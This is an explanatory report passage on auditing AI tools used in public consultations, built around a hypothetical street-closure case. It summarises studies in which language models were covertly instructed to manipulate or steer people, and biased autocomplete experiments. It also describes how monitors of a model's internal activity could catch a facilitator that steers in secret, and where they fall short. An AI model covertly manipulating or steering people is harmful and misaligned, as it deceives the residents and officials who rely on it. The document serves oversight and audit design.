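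Hewitt and colleagues would rather investigate each large divergence from the polls separately, especially any that benefits the company behind the model, than have developers train models to match the polls. They concede that the experts who write a poll's briefings make choices of their own, and that an AI might sometimes inform people better than the poll did. Their approach seems right for Mill Street, where a mismatch would be a reason to read the transcripts. The council would have to run its own poll first, since nobody has polled the town about the street.

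### Persuasion and manipulation

The size and direction of a shift don't show how the AI caused it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation by the method of influence. In rational persuasion, the AI is open about its goal and offers facts and reasons that a person can examine. Manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Giving an accurate accident count for the Mill Street crossing is rational persuasion, while telling the florist that only someone who doesn't care about children would oppose the closure is manipulation, even if it doesn't change her mind.

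One study tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, with tasks about public policy, investments and health supplements. Participants were randomly assigned to read cards that favoured one option or to chat with the model in one of two versions. Both versions had a covert goal of winning participants over to one option, but one was instructed not to deceive them and the other to use manipulative techniques. Afterwards, participants gave their opinions again and could act on them, for example by signing a petition or donating part of their payment.

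An AI judge searched the conversations about public policy for eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of the responses from the model with manipulative instructions and in 8.8% of the responses from the other version. Despite this gap, the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs about public policy. Both did so more often than the cards.

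Results varied considerably by subject. The AI's advantage over the cards was largest on investments. On health, the model without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen a belief people already held. Participants in India responded differently from those in the UK and the US on most measures, so a supplier's test results from one country may not apply in another.

Techniques such as disparaging other people correlated with more belief change, while techniques such as appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less. The researchers did not assign techniques at random, so this does not show that appeals to guilt backfire. The model may have used them when someone was already resisting.

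An auditor therefore has to examine methods and effects separately. A search for the eight techniques would also miss a facilitator that makes only true and polite points but has secret instructions to favour closure. Akbulut and colleagues define rational persuasion as requiring the persuader to be open about its goal, so no message met the definition, even from the model told not to deceive.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 Americans to act as a city's mayor and divide money between four public services, with advice from a chatbot that was secretly liberal, conservative or neutral. Democrats who consulted the conservative chatbot cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and gave veterans 5.5 points more. The three chatbots did not differ significantly in the persuasion techniques they used, but the biased ones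 emphasised different considerations, such as safety or equality. A Mill Street facilitator could do the same by always asking about the crossing and never about deliveries, so the auditor should also count the topics it raises.

### Assistants that finish people's sentences

Writing with an AI can change opinions even when the AI never addresses the writer. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large experiment on this. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly set it to argue for one side.

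People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that it was good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. People's opinions also changed. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The change in the posts also appeared among people who took four to six minutes to write their five sentences, so laziness doesn't fully explain it.

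The latest study, by a team that includes Mor Naaman of Cornell University, who also worked on the 2023 experiment, appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that over 2,500 people in two experiments wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal or whether felons should be allowed to vote. On a scale from 1 to 5, those with a biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than those without one. That is about 0.12 on the 0-to-1 scale for Mill Street.

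The shift also appeared among people who accepted none of the suggestions. They were not a random sample. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions, so one would expect those who accepted none to end up further from its position than average, which makes the result more striking.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The researchers interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them, and analysed logs of 1,291 sessions. Suggestions arrived before writers had worked out what they thought, so they judged the AI's ideas instead of looking for their own. Topics the AI had suggested were more likely to appear in the final essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers felt fully in control because they could always have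 changed the text.

If this explanation is right, the rewrite button on Mill Street is less risky than autocomplete, because residents write a draft before they press it. The experiments used assistants that researchers had deliberately made one-sided, so they don't show what an ordinary assistant does. If the company added autocomplete to the comment box, the auditor would need to test it separately.

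Most people in these experiments did not notice the bias or were divided about it.

| Experiment | Participants | How many noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | 1,506 | 10% of those who agreed with the assistant and 30% of those who disagreed found it unbalanced |
| Fisher and colleagues | 299 | 54% of those with a biased chatbot identified it as biased |
| The 2026 study, as reported by Science News | Over 2,500 | About three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced |

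The 54% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many people would also call a neutral chatbot biased. An auditor who asks residents whether the AI seemed fair should ask the same question of a second group, who used a version that has passed the tests for bias, and compare the answers.

Noticing the bias may not protect people from it. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in influence between participants who recognised the bias and those who didn't, though they caution that their sample may have been too small to detect one. Naaman told Scientific American that in the 2026 study, his team warned people about the bias before or after the task and that their attitudes still shifted. A notice above the Mill Street comment box would be honest, but the council couldn't rely on it to prevent steering.

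These experiments measured opinions soon after people had used the AI, but the councillors may vote weeks later. The auditor should survey the same residents again just before the vote, and recruit extra residents at the start because some won't reply to the second survey.

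## What outsiders need to see to verify an operator's claims

When the Mill Street consultation closes, the company publishes its summary and the group statement, along with four assurances about how it produced them. Residents can't verify any of the assurances by reading the two texts, because the evidence is in the company's records.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman et al., 2025) calls what outsiders need "legibility": how far people can obtain, understand and verify information about the design of a process, how the organisers ran it, the decisions, and the reasons and inputs behind them. Records often meet one of these requirements and fail another. For example, an operator might publish a 40-gigabyte log that almost nobody can understand, or a readable page headed "How we used AI" that outsiders have no way to verify.

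| Claim | Record needed | Who can check it | What stays unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Every contribution was read" | All submissions, a receipt for each resident, the exact text sent to the model | Participants for their own comments, the appointed auditor for the full list | Whether a comment made any difference |
| "The stated rule chose this statement" | The rule and the date the council fixed it, all candidates, predicted and real rankings | The organiser and the auditor; the public too, if the rankings can be released safely | Whether the predictions were right and the candidates varied enough |
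| "This is the model and prompt that ran" | Model version, prompt and settings, fixed in advance; logs of the live system | The public for the dates, the auditor for the match with the live system | Runs outside the log |
| "No side was favoured" | All drafts, originals beside edits, test results for each side | The auditor, with participants as raters; the public sees totals | Biases too small for the tests, and what counts as equal treatment |

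### Showing that every comment went in

The software that sends comments to a language model can fail without anyone noticing. If the company sends 1,000 comments in batches of 100 and one batch fails, the summary will still read well without the missing comments. The log should therefore include the number of comments received, the number sent and the text of each batch, so that the auditor can check whether any were left out.

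Residents can check their own comments with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a public formula computes from a file and that serves as its fingerprint. Changing one comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. The company computes a fingerprint for each comment, combines the fingerprints in pairs, computes a new fingerprint for each pair, and repeats this until only one is left, which it publishes. For 1,000 comments this takes ten rounds. The florist can then confirm that her comment is on the list with just the comment and ten fingerprints, and she learns nothing about what her neighbours wrote. (The company should add a random string to each comment first. Otherwise someone could guess a short comment such as "No" and test the guess against its fingerprint.)

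The method works even if few residents use it. If the company leaves out 50 comments and each resident has a 5% chance of checking, the chance that somebody notices is 92%. If it leaves out only the florist's, the chance is 5%. Residents also need a signed receipt when they submit, or the company could reply that the missing comment never arrived. None of this exposes comments that shouldn't be on the list, such as the parking company's 300 generated comments, which would all have valid receipts.

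A summary may also contain points that nobody made. Tessler and colleagues raise this worry about statements that combine 1,000 opinions, and they cite a 2022 experiment in which AI-written criticisms helped people find more flaws in summaries. The auditor could ask a second model to list every sentence for which it finds no supporting comment, then search the comments by hand. The second model may miss some unsupported sentences, but the auditor can quickly check the ones it lists.

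### Fixing the choices before the result

Fingerprints can also tie the company to choices it made in advance. In a cryptographic commitment, the company publishes a file's fingerprint but keeps the file private. If the auditor later receives the file and computes the same fingerprint, nobody has changed the file since the fingerprint was published. On Mill Street, the order could be as follows.

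1. Before the website opens, the company publishes fingerprints of the prompt, the settings, the model version and the voting rule.
2. When comments close, it publishes a fingerprint of the full list, in the order in which the model will receive it.
3. A public lottery draw the next day supplies the seed, the number from which the software derives the model's random choices of words.
4. The company runs the model once and publishes the summary with a fingerprint of the log.
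5. The auditor receives the files, checks every fingerprint and repeats the run.

If the company knew the seed before it fixed the prompt, it could try small changes to the wording until it got a summary it liked. It could also publish fingerprints of 20 prompts and later reveal only the prompt that suited it best, so the council should print a single set of fingerprints in its own minutes.

The auditor can repeat the run only with the same model. Some services offer a model under a name such as "latest" and occasionally replace the model behind it, so the contract should specify a dated version. Suppliers also retire old versions, but the council can keep its own copy of a model if anyone can download its weights. Even the same model with identical settings doesn't always produce identical text, because the hardware may round its calculations differently when it is busy. The auditor should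 find out how often repeated runs agree before treating a mismatch as suspicious.

### Twenty drafts and one summary

If the company can choose the seed, or if runs don't repeat exactly, it can generate another draft when it dislikes the first. Suppose an unbiased model's summaries of the Mill Street comments have an average stance of 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.04 between runs. An operator who favours closure publishes whichever draft leans furthest that way. If the variation follows a bell curve, these are the average results.

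| Drafts | Average gain, in standard deviations | Average stance of the published summary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.60 |

An operator who generates 20 drafts and publishes the one that leans furthest toward its preferred side gains about 1.9 standard deviations of lean, even if the model would pass every test for bias. The operator used the published prompt, and the summary is a genuine output of the model. If the auditor reruns the model 100 times, about three of the new summaries will lean at least as far, so an honest operator could have got the same text by luck. With a log that contains all 20 drafts, the auditor can tell whether the operator selected the summary for its lean.

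Without the log, an auditor could find the pattern only across several consultations. If the company has written honest summaries for nine towns, their average lean in the direction its clients prefer will rarely exceed 0.7 standard deviations. An average of 1.9 would be very hard to explain by chance.

The operator may not intend any of this. Suppose an employee picks the draft that reads best, and drafts that read well also tend to favour closure, with a correlation of 0.5. The published summary will still favour closure by about 0.9 standard deviations more than the typical draft, on average. Generating many drafts is acceptable in itself, and it was the sensible way to produce a list of questions that represents everyone. But the company needs to set the selection criterion in advance and keep the rejected drafts.

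A log can look complete and still omit runs. If the company rents its model from a supplier, the auditor can compare the log with the supplier's invoices. If the supplier billed for 20 runs and the log shows one, the company would need to explain the difference. A company that runs the model on its own computers has no such invoices, so the council could require every request to pass through a server that the auditor controls. The auditor would still have no record of drafts that an employee generated at home.

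### Proving which model answered

A commitment shows that a prompt existed on a certain date, but the live system may have used a different one, as the gap in Grok's published prompts illustrates. Users also cannot currently check whether a reply came from the model a developer names, according to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). A routing service may have substituted a different model to save money, or an attacker may have tampered with the text in transit.

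Anthropic and several academic and industry partners have built a prototype called FlashProve. The provider commits once to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and then sends each reply with a cryptographic proof that those weights produced it. The proof doesn't disclose the weights.

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports measurements for one open model with 400 billion parameters. The commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) is nearly 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Generating replies with proofs requires about 72 times as much computing per graphics processor as generating them without proofs, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested.

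At that price, the company might be able to afford a proof for the one summary that goes to the councillors, but probably not for every time someone presses the rewrite button. The software is also new. It exists as a paper, a formally verified protocol and running code, and Pogorelec notes that the team does not promise that all three match.

A valid proof would show that the tested model wrote the summary. It would not reveal the other 19 drafts, since each could have a valid proof too. As with the Belief Engine's argument records, the inputs could be unfair even if the calculation is correct.

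### Opinions that identify people

These records contain people's opinions about a local dispute, and a shopkeeper who opposes a road safety plan might lose customers if that became known. Tessler and colleagues leave the protection of sensitive opinions as an open question. They also say one advantage of their machine is that nobody needs to know who holds which view, and a full audit trail reduces that advantage.

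The easiest protection is redaction, where the company removes names and addresses and publishes the rest. But Mill Street has only one florist, so a comment about flowers spoiling in a van identifies her without a name. If the company also removes the mention of flowers, outsiders can't check whether the summary captured her point. Votes can identify people too. Five statements with three possible answers each allow 243 combinations, and only 146 people voted, so someone who knows how a neighbour voted on those five may be able to find that neighbour's whole record.

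Restricted access keeps the evidence intact. The appointed auditor reads everything under a duty of confidentiality and publishes only findings. However, everyone else has to trust the auditor, and a leak would expose all the residents at once.

The company could instead release only totals, but changes in the totals can reveal an individual's view. Suppose it reports that 12 of 18 shopkeepers oppose the closure. The florist then withdraws her comment, and the updated total is 11 of 17. Anyone who knows that she withdrew can tell that she opposed the closure.

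Zaghouani recommends differential privacy for such totals, which adds random noise so that a published figure is nearly as likely with any one person's data as without it. At a common setting, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4 people. That hardly matters for the 900 comments in favour of closure, but the shopkeepers are a small group, and the noise moves their published number by more than two people about one time in seven. The company also needs to add more noise if it publishes many totals about the same people. Differential privacy therefore most distorts the figures that show whether a small group was left out.

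No single method works for everything, so the council could give different people different records. The public would get the rules, prompts, fingerprints, candidate statements and totals for large groups. Residents would get everything about their own comments, and the auditor would get the rest. Zaghouani also suggests letting participants choose who can see the links between their comments and the text, and deleting unnecessary data afterwards. On Mill Street, deletion should wait until the complaints deadline has passed. If shopkeepers refuse consent more often than parents, the auditor must report this, because the remaining links will represent parents better than shopkeepers.

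Someone who has read the full records can vouch for a redacted version. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this for Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR read the unredacted report and judged the redactions by four criteria, including their scope and whether it agreed with the stated reasons for them. The auditor on Mill Street could confirm that the company had blacked out shopkeepers' identities but not their objections.

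### Challenging the text

Residents know better than any auditor whether a text misrepresents them, but they need a way to get it corrected. Zaghouani's framework, which traces each clause to its sources, also lets participants challenge the text. A participant marks a clause, attaches the original comment and explains the problem in at most 100 words. The system then offers two or three new wordings. Participants get an answer within four hours and can take an unresolved dispute to a human facilitator.

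To prevent flooding, each participant can make only three challenges per round. Members of underrepresented groups get 3 + 2 · (1 − p), where p is the group's share of the participants. For the 18 shopkeepers among 146 voters, this comes to 4.75, so each gets one extra challenge, or two if the company rounds up.

The framework's example is a discussion of urban transport with 200 participants, 12 of whom argue for disability access. A draft mentions "inclusive design". The software gives the draft a score of 0.52 for how closely it matches the group's comments, below the suggested warning level of 0.7. One of the 12 objects that the clause omits wheelchair-accessible vehicles, which were their main point. The system offers three alternatives, the participant picks one, and the software scores the statement again and logs the change.

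This is quick, but it means one person has rewritten a statement on behalf of 200. As a safeguard, a random selection of participants later reviews the text, and then everyone votes on it, with a minimum turnout. A set share of active participants, for example 20%, can also force an output to be reconsidered. On Mill Street that would take 30 of the 146 voters, so the shopkeepers could not do it alone.

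Zaghouani lists properties that software could check automatically in the log after each round:

- every minority group reaches a minimum match with the text
- every challenge gets a response on time
- every clause has at least one source in which the system has more than 50% confidence
- the total score for omitted criticisms stays below an agreed limit

An operator could meet all four and still treat residents badly. It could reply on time with nothing more than "we have noted your concern." Similarity scores can also miss a reversal of meaning, so a clause that contradicts the florist might count as representing her. Zaghouani recognises part of the problem and asks for thresholds that match human judgments and for exit surveys on whether challenges led to a real answer.

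The computing would be affordable. Zaghouani estimates that a deliberation with 500 participants would cost about $8 in model fees and take a facilitator half an hour to review. With 50,000 participants, the fees would rise to $800 and the review would take more than 24 hours. If most residents used their three challenges, the human time would surely be much greater. It is unknown whether people trust a text more when they can see its sources, and Zaghouani acknowledges that showing them might sometimes reduce trust.

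### Looking inside the model

Tessler and colleagues want to design an AI mediator to be fair and then use interpretability tools to verify continuously that it behaves that way. Their main example is an analysis of how much majority and minority opinions influence the final statement. This analysis uses only texts, whereas interpretability usually means studying a model's internal activity to find out how it produces an output.

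The experiment with scripted peers showed that internal activity can contain information that the text lacks, so internal evidence could help when the text seems harmless. A facilitator might ask only polite and relevant questions while its internal activity shows that it is tracking which residents oppose the closure and choosing questions to weaken their case. Internal evidence might also show that the reward model relies on a resident's spelling when it predicts a ranking.

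Current tools are not good enough to certify a mediator. Nobody can yet fully explain how a large language model produces its text, and Tessler and colleagues themselves call for more work on interpretability techniques.

An auditor could still use a monitor, a program that reads a model's internal activity and flags suspicious messages. But even a fairly accurate monitor would produce mostly false alarms if steering is rare. Suppose the Mill Street facilitator writes 10,000 messages and 20 of them steer. A monitor that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will flag 18 steering messages and about 200 harmless ones. These flags would help the auditor choose which messages to read first. But if the monitor flags nothing, that is weak evidence that no steering occurred, since nobody knows how many kinds of steering it would miss. A council that rents a closed model also usually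 can't examine the model's internal activity. For now, the auditor should use these tools to find suspicious cases and then check them with the tests on texts and groups.

### What evaluators may see and publish

If an auditor's access is restricted, residents need to know what the auditor saw and what the company kept out of the report. AI companies and their evaluators negotiated such terms in the autumn of 2026. Their concern was the dangers of the most advanced models, but a contract for a consultation must cover many of the same issues.

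The negotiations were contentious. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced an arrangement with METR and argued that, because some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, evaluators should see it and share their evidence and conclusions with the public. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Two of them, Apollo Research and Transluce, published their own details in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively.

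| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six people from METR; other evaluators get less access | Apollo Research (six people, four months), Transluce (six weeks), METR and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's, with company equipment and workspace | Limited to a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Each organisation publishes independently |
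| Company's rights | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's terms for METR are broader. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, makes the same complaint but welcomes the pilot and considers all four organisations good choices.

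An audit's narrow scope matters because the public may not notice it. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, so its report won't establish how OpenAI monitors its models in use. If the Mill Street contract let the auditor examine only the rewrite button, the company could truthfully announce that it had passed an independent audit, and residents might assume the audit covered the group statement. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, and Apollo made this agreement an essential part of its pilot. Mill Street's auditor should insist on the same right.

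Giving an evaluator broad access doesn't guarantee that the public sees much evidence. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on redacted material, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it. Another evaluator couldn't repeat the assessment from the published version. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face argued that repeatable tests matter alongside access.

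Trust in an evaluation depends on the evaluator's independence. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. But it acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is still no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they report.

Unless the law gives Mill Street's auditor a right to the company's records, the council has to put the terms of access in the contract before the consultation opens. The company may well argue that its prompt is a trade secret. The council could then agree that the auditor will read the prompt but not publish it, and limit redactions to personal data and a short list of secrets that both sides draw up in advance. The auditor would be free to describe each redaction and explain whether the findings depend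 on it. The contract also needs to strictly limit how long the company can hold back the audit, because a one-month delay would leave councillors who vote in three weeks without it.

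## Who can require an audit and act on the result

If the Mill Street contract doesn't entitle the auditor to see the company's prompt, the auditor has to find a law that does. If the city is in the European Union, two laws might help. The AI Act regulates AI systems and the models behind them, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined both laws after finding slanted edits and explanations, and concluded that such slants are a problem but legal.

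### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, as the law firm Cooley notes, although Tsirtsis and colleagues describe it as not yet in force. Its duties begin in stages, and in July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed some of them. The dates below for general-purpose models come from Agent Liability EU, a small specialist website; those for labelling come from the law firm Cobalt; and those for marking and high-risk systems come from AKOS, a Slovenian regulator.

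| Duty | Who has it | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Document and evaluate general-purpose models | Model developers | 2 August 2025 |
| Label certain AI-written texts for the public | Organisations that use AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI output so that software can recognise it | Developers of AI systems | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Meet the rules for high-risk uses, including influencing votes | Mainly developers of those systems | 2 December 2027 |

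The high-risk rules would help an auditor most. They require developers to manage risks, test for bias, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. They cover AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. Tsirtsis and colleagues point out that a feature for improving posts isn't intended to do either, so the rules don't apply even if it shifts opinion.

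In the Mill Street case, even deliberate steering would probably fall outside the category, because a consultation followed by a council vote is neither an election nor a referendum. If the city held a referendum on the closure, the category would cover a chatbot built to win votes for it, but it still wouldn't cover the rewrite button.

Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that the Act could apply if research showed that design choices influence how people vote. That seems optimistic, because the rule depends on a system's purpose, and evidence of an effect doesn't establish a purpose. An audit could still help, because an operator that keeps an instruction after learning that it favours one side will find it harder to deny that it intended the result.

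The duties for general-purpose models already apply. Developers must document how they trained and tested a model, and tell the companies that build on it what it can and can't do. Tsirtsis and colleagues find it unclear whether these duties include testing for slanted edits or disclosing them.

Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations must also evaluate them, reduce any "systemic risks" and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees them. The Omnibus expanded the office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). But a small model can slant text as well as a large one. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter for each token of text. The Gemma model that reversed most of the tweets against feminism has 12 billion parameters, so it would reach the threshold only after training on about 140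 trillion tokens, far more than developers normally use for a model that small.

Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that slanted edits by the largest models count as a systemic risk, a category they associate with illegal, false or discriminatory content. The Act's explanatory text, which they quote in a footnote, gives some support for a broader reading because it mentions "harmful bias and discrimination with risks to individuals, communities or societies" and threats to democratic values. Explanatory text guides interpretation but creates no duty by itself, so a regulator could argue for the broader reading but might not win.

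The labelling rule may matter more to a council than to a social network. Anyone who uses AI to generate or manipulate text, and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose that AI was used. Tsirtsis and colleagues think the rule will seldom apply to platforms, but the Mill Street summary fits the description well. However, the duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it, so an official who reads the page and signs it off could lawfully publish it without a label. Residents would also learn from a label only that AI was involved, not which way it leaned.

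### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users, which must assess and reduce systemic risks, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. X and LinkedIn meet this threshold, so researchers studying the guideline behind most of Grok's lean on abortion could in principle request records from the live feature. The Mill Street website, with 146 voters, is too small for these duties to apply.

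Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that slanted AI text qualifies as a systemic risk, since disinformation has to be false or misleading and a slanted edit may be neither. But the DSA's list, as they summarise it, also includes negative effects on civic discourse and elections, which don't require a false statement. The lack of evidence may be a bigger obstacle than the DSA's wording, because their results on collective opinion come from simulations and they accept that nobody has yet established the causal link in real users.

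They also question whether the EU would enforce the rules against American companies. They cite a report that all platforms have withdrawn from a voluntary commitment to fund an independent body that would give researchers data. However, the EU has enforced the DSA against at least one American company, fining X €120 million in 2025 for breaching it.

Data protection authorities can investigate organisations of any size, but only about personal data. *Kilenc tanút már meghallgatott a NAIH a Tisza Világ ügyében* (Zoltai, 2026) reports that Hungary's authority had heard nine witnesses by early September 2026 about a data breach in Tisza Világ, an app of the governing Tisza party. The authority's time limit in the case was 150 days. Such an authority could find out who had copied the florist's comment, but only long after the councillors had voted. It has no remit to check whether her views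 were summarised fairly.

Tsirtsis and colleagues are therefore right about the gap, but it differs between large platforms and local consultations like Mill Street. The law might cover slanted AI text on large platforms if regulators chose to argue that it does and had the evidence. In a local consultation, no regulator has a clear power to demand the prompt, the discarded drafts or the rankings, so the council can get them only by contract.

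### Contracts and certificates

Councils often waste that opportunity. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Weinberg (2026) says that public bodies buying these tools typically have few technical staff, so they write loose specifications that suppliers interpret generously. The contracts contain accountability clauses that nobody can enforce, and the buyers routinely waive their right to audit the algorithms or use it poorly.

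Besides better clauses, he wants public bodies to hire people who can carry out a meaningful audit, and to make contract renewal depend on the audit. A small council can't easily compete for such people, but several councils could share one auditor, who would also learn how the same supplier's system behaved in other towns.

With certification, each council would not have to assess AI tools from scratch. Weinberg says that AI tools for public deliberation have no established international standard, whereas electoral technology has international monitoring norms. He suggests that the OECD, the International Organization for Standardization or a body such as the Partnership on AI set minimum requirements for transparency, auditability, control of data and the protection of minority voices.

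His proposed minority-voice standard would require an AI summariser to preserve dissenting and rare contributions about as well as people summarising without AI, as measured in independent tests. A tool that failed could not be used in public deliberation.

The comparison with people is practical, but the bar may be low, because human moderators' lists of questions failed the group test on half the panels De and colleagues studied. The standard also needs a definition of "rare". In Weinberg's example, 200 of 10,000 comments on a transit plan concern one immigrant neighbourhood. Under the group test, 200 people would have a claim only if the summary made at least 50 points. A certificate based on that test would therefore allow the omission Weinberg wants to prevent.

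The test would also have to be large. Suppose human summaries preserve 60% of rare comments and a new tool preserves 50%. The certifier would need about 385 rare comments summarised by people and another 385 summarised by the tool to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference. A supplier that tested only 20 of each would probably find no significant difference and could advertise that result.

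Even a sound certificate covers only the version and settings the certifier tested. The company on Mill Street may buy a certified summariser and add its own instruction, or the council may ask a leading question. Certification can rule out bad tools before the council signs a contract, but the council still needs an audit of its own consultation.

### How much power the consultation has

How much an audit matters also depends on what the council will do with the result. The Democracy Levels framework of Ovadya and colleagues describes how far an authority has handed a type of decision to a democratic process. They designed it mainly for decisions about AI, such as the rules a chatbot should follow, but its levels also apply to a decision about closing a street.

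| Level | Rule | On Mill Street |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The authority decides alone | The council closes the street without asking |
| 1 | The process informs the authority | Councillors read the group statement, then vote as they like |
| 2 | The authority carries out the result unless it amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance | The closure goes ahead unless, for example, the police object on safety grounds |
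| 3 | The result is binding if it is feasible | The residents' choice is final |
| 4 | Certain events automatically start a binding process | Any plan to close a street triggers a consultation |
| 5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how such processes take place | Residents help write the rules for all consultations |

The Mill Street consultation is at level 1, so if the auditor finds a lean, the councillors can allow for it when they vote. At level 3 they couldn't, so the audit would have to be finished before the result takes effect. Ovadya and colleagues argue more generally that moving to a higher level is risky if participants are uninformed or unrepresentative, or if the process is easy to manipulate, because the authority may bind itself to a bad decision.

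The council can use the framework to announce the level before residents take part, and the auditor can then check whether the council kept to it. The framework does not give anyone a right to see records.

### Engaged California and Közhang

Engaged California is a state government programme whose first topic was how to rebuild after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. Weinberg cites it as an example of AI grouping thousands of contributions into themes while preserving minority positions. He argues that such a complex subject needs qualitative coding, which means sorting comments by meaning, and that only AI can do this at scale. That is an overstatement, because British analysts code consultations of that size by hand, though slowly.

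An auditor could test the claim about minority positions by asking for the original comments, the list of themes, the sorting instructions, and the theme the AI gave each comment. Two people would then sort a sample without seeing the AI's choices. If the AI's choices differ from theirs on 10% of a random 300 comments, the rate across all comments is probably within about 3.4 percentage points of that. But if only 30 of the 300 come from renters, the margin of error for renters is about 11 points, too wide to show whether the AI missorts renters' comments more often than homeowners'. The auditor should sample extra comments from renters and other small groups.

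Weinberg also thinks participants should see how the system categorised their contributions and be able to report mistakes. He says publicly sponsored consultations still largely fall short of this.

Hungary's Közhang (roughly "public voice") would need a wider audit. Márk Radnai, a government commissioner and vice-president of the Tisza party, announced the project in August 2026. The planned process gives people background material on a topic, then collects their views through an interactive story. A system looks for patterns in the responses, independent experts interpret them, and decision-makers receive proposals. 444.hu's *A Tisza mindenkit meg akar hallgatni* (2026), an opinion piece by Judit Mihalik, reports that Közhang would use AI to process the responses.

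Levente Szabados, an AI expert, said before the launch that nobody outside yet knew exactly how the platform would work (Frank, 2026, *Nemzeti konzultáció helyett az AI alakíthatja majd a közös álláspontot*). More than 64,000 people had already registered when Amnesty International's Hungarian branch asked how the AI would summarise opinions and what would guarantee that minority views reached decision-makers. Amnesty also objected that a non-profit company owned by one private individual controlled the data for what was in effect a government programme (Ancsy, 2026, *Amnesty*).

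The platform opened on 31 August with a consultation on reforming public media. More than 16,000 people took part over two months, according to Magyar Hírlap's *Lezárult a közmédia megújulásáról szóló társadalmi egyeztetés* (2026). According to the published evaluation, the organisers processed the answers anonymously and in aggregate, and weighted them to match adult internet users. Graduates and people from Budapest were overrepresented, so their answers counted for less.

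An auditor would want to see the results before and after weighting, because weighting can give fake participants extra influence. Közhang allows anonymous participation, and Szabados warned that bots could distort the results. Suppose 60% of participants say they are graduates, compared with 30% of the population. To match the population, each graduate counts as 0.5 of a person and everyone else as 1.75. If 500 of the 16,000 participants are bots that claim to have no degree, they make up 3% of the responses but 5.5% of the weighted result.

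The auditor also needs to check the categories. On the main purpose of public media, 34% of participants chose credible, factual news and 15% chose political independence. If people answered in their own words, a person or program had to decide which category fit an answer such as "news that isn't written by the government". The auditor would ask who or what sorted the answers, with what instructions, and how often two people would agree with the result.

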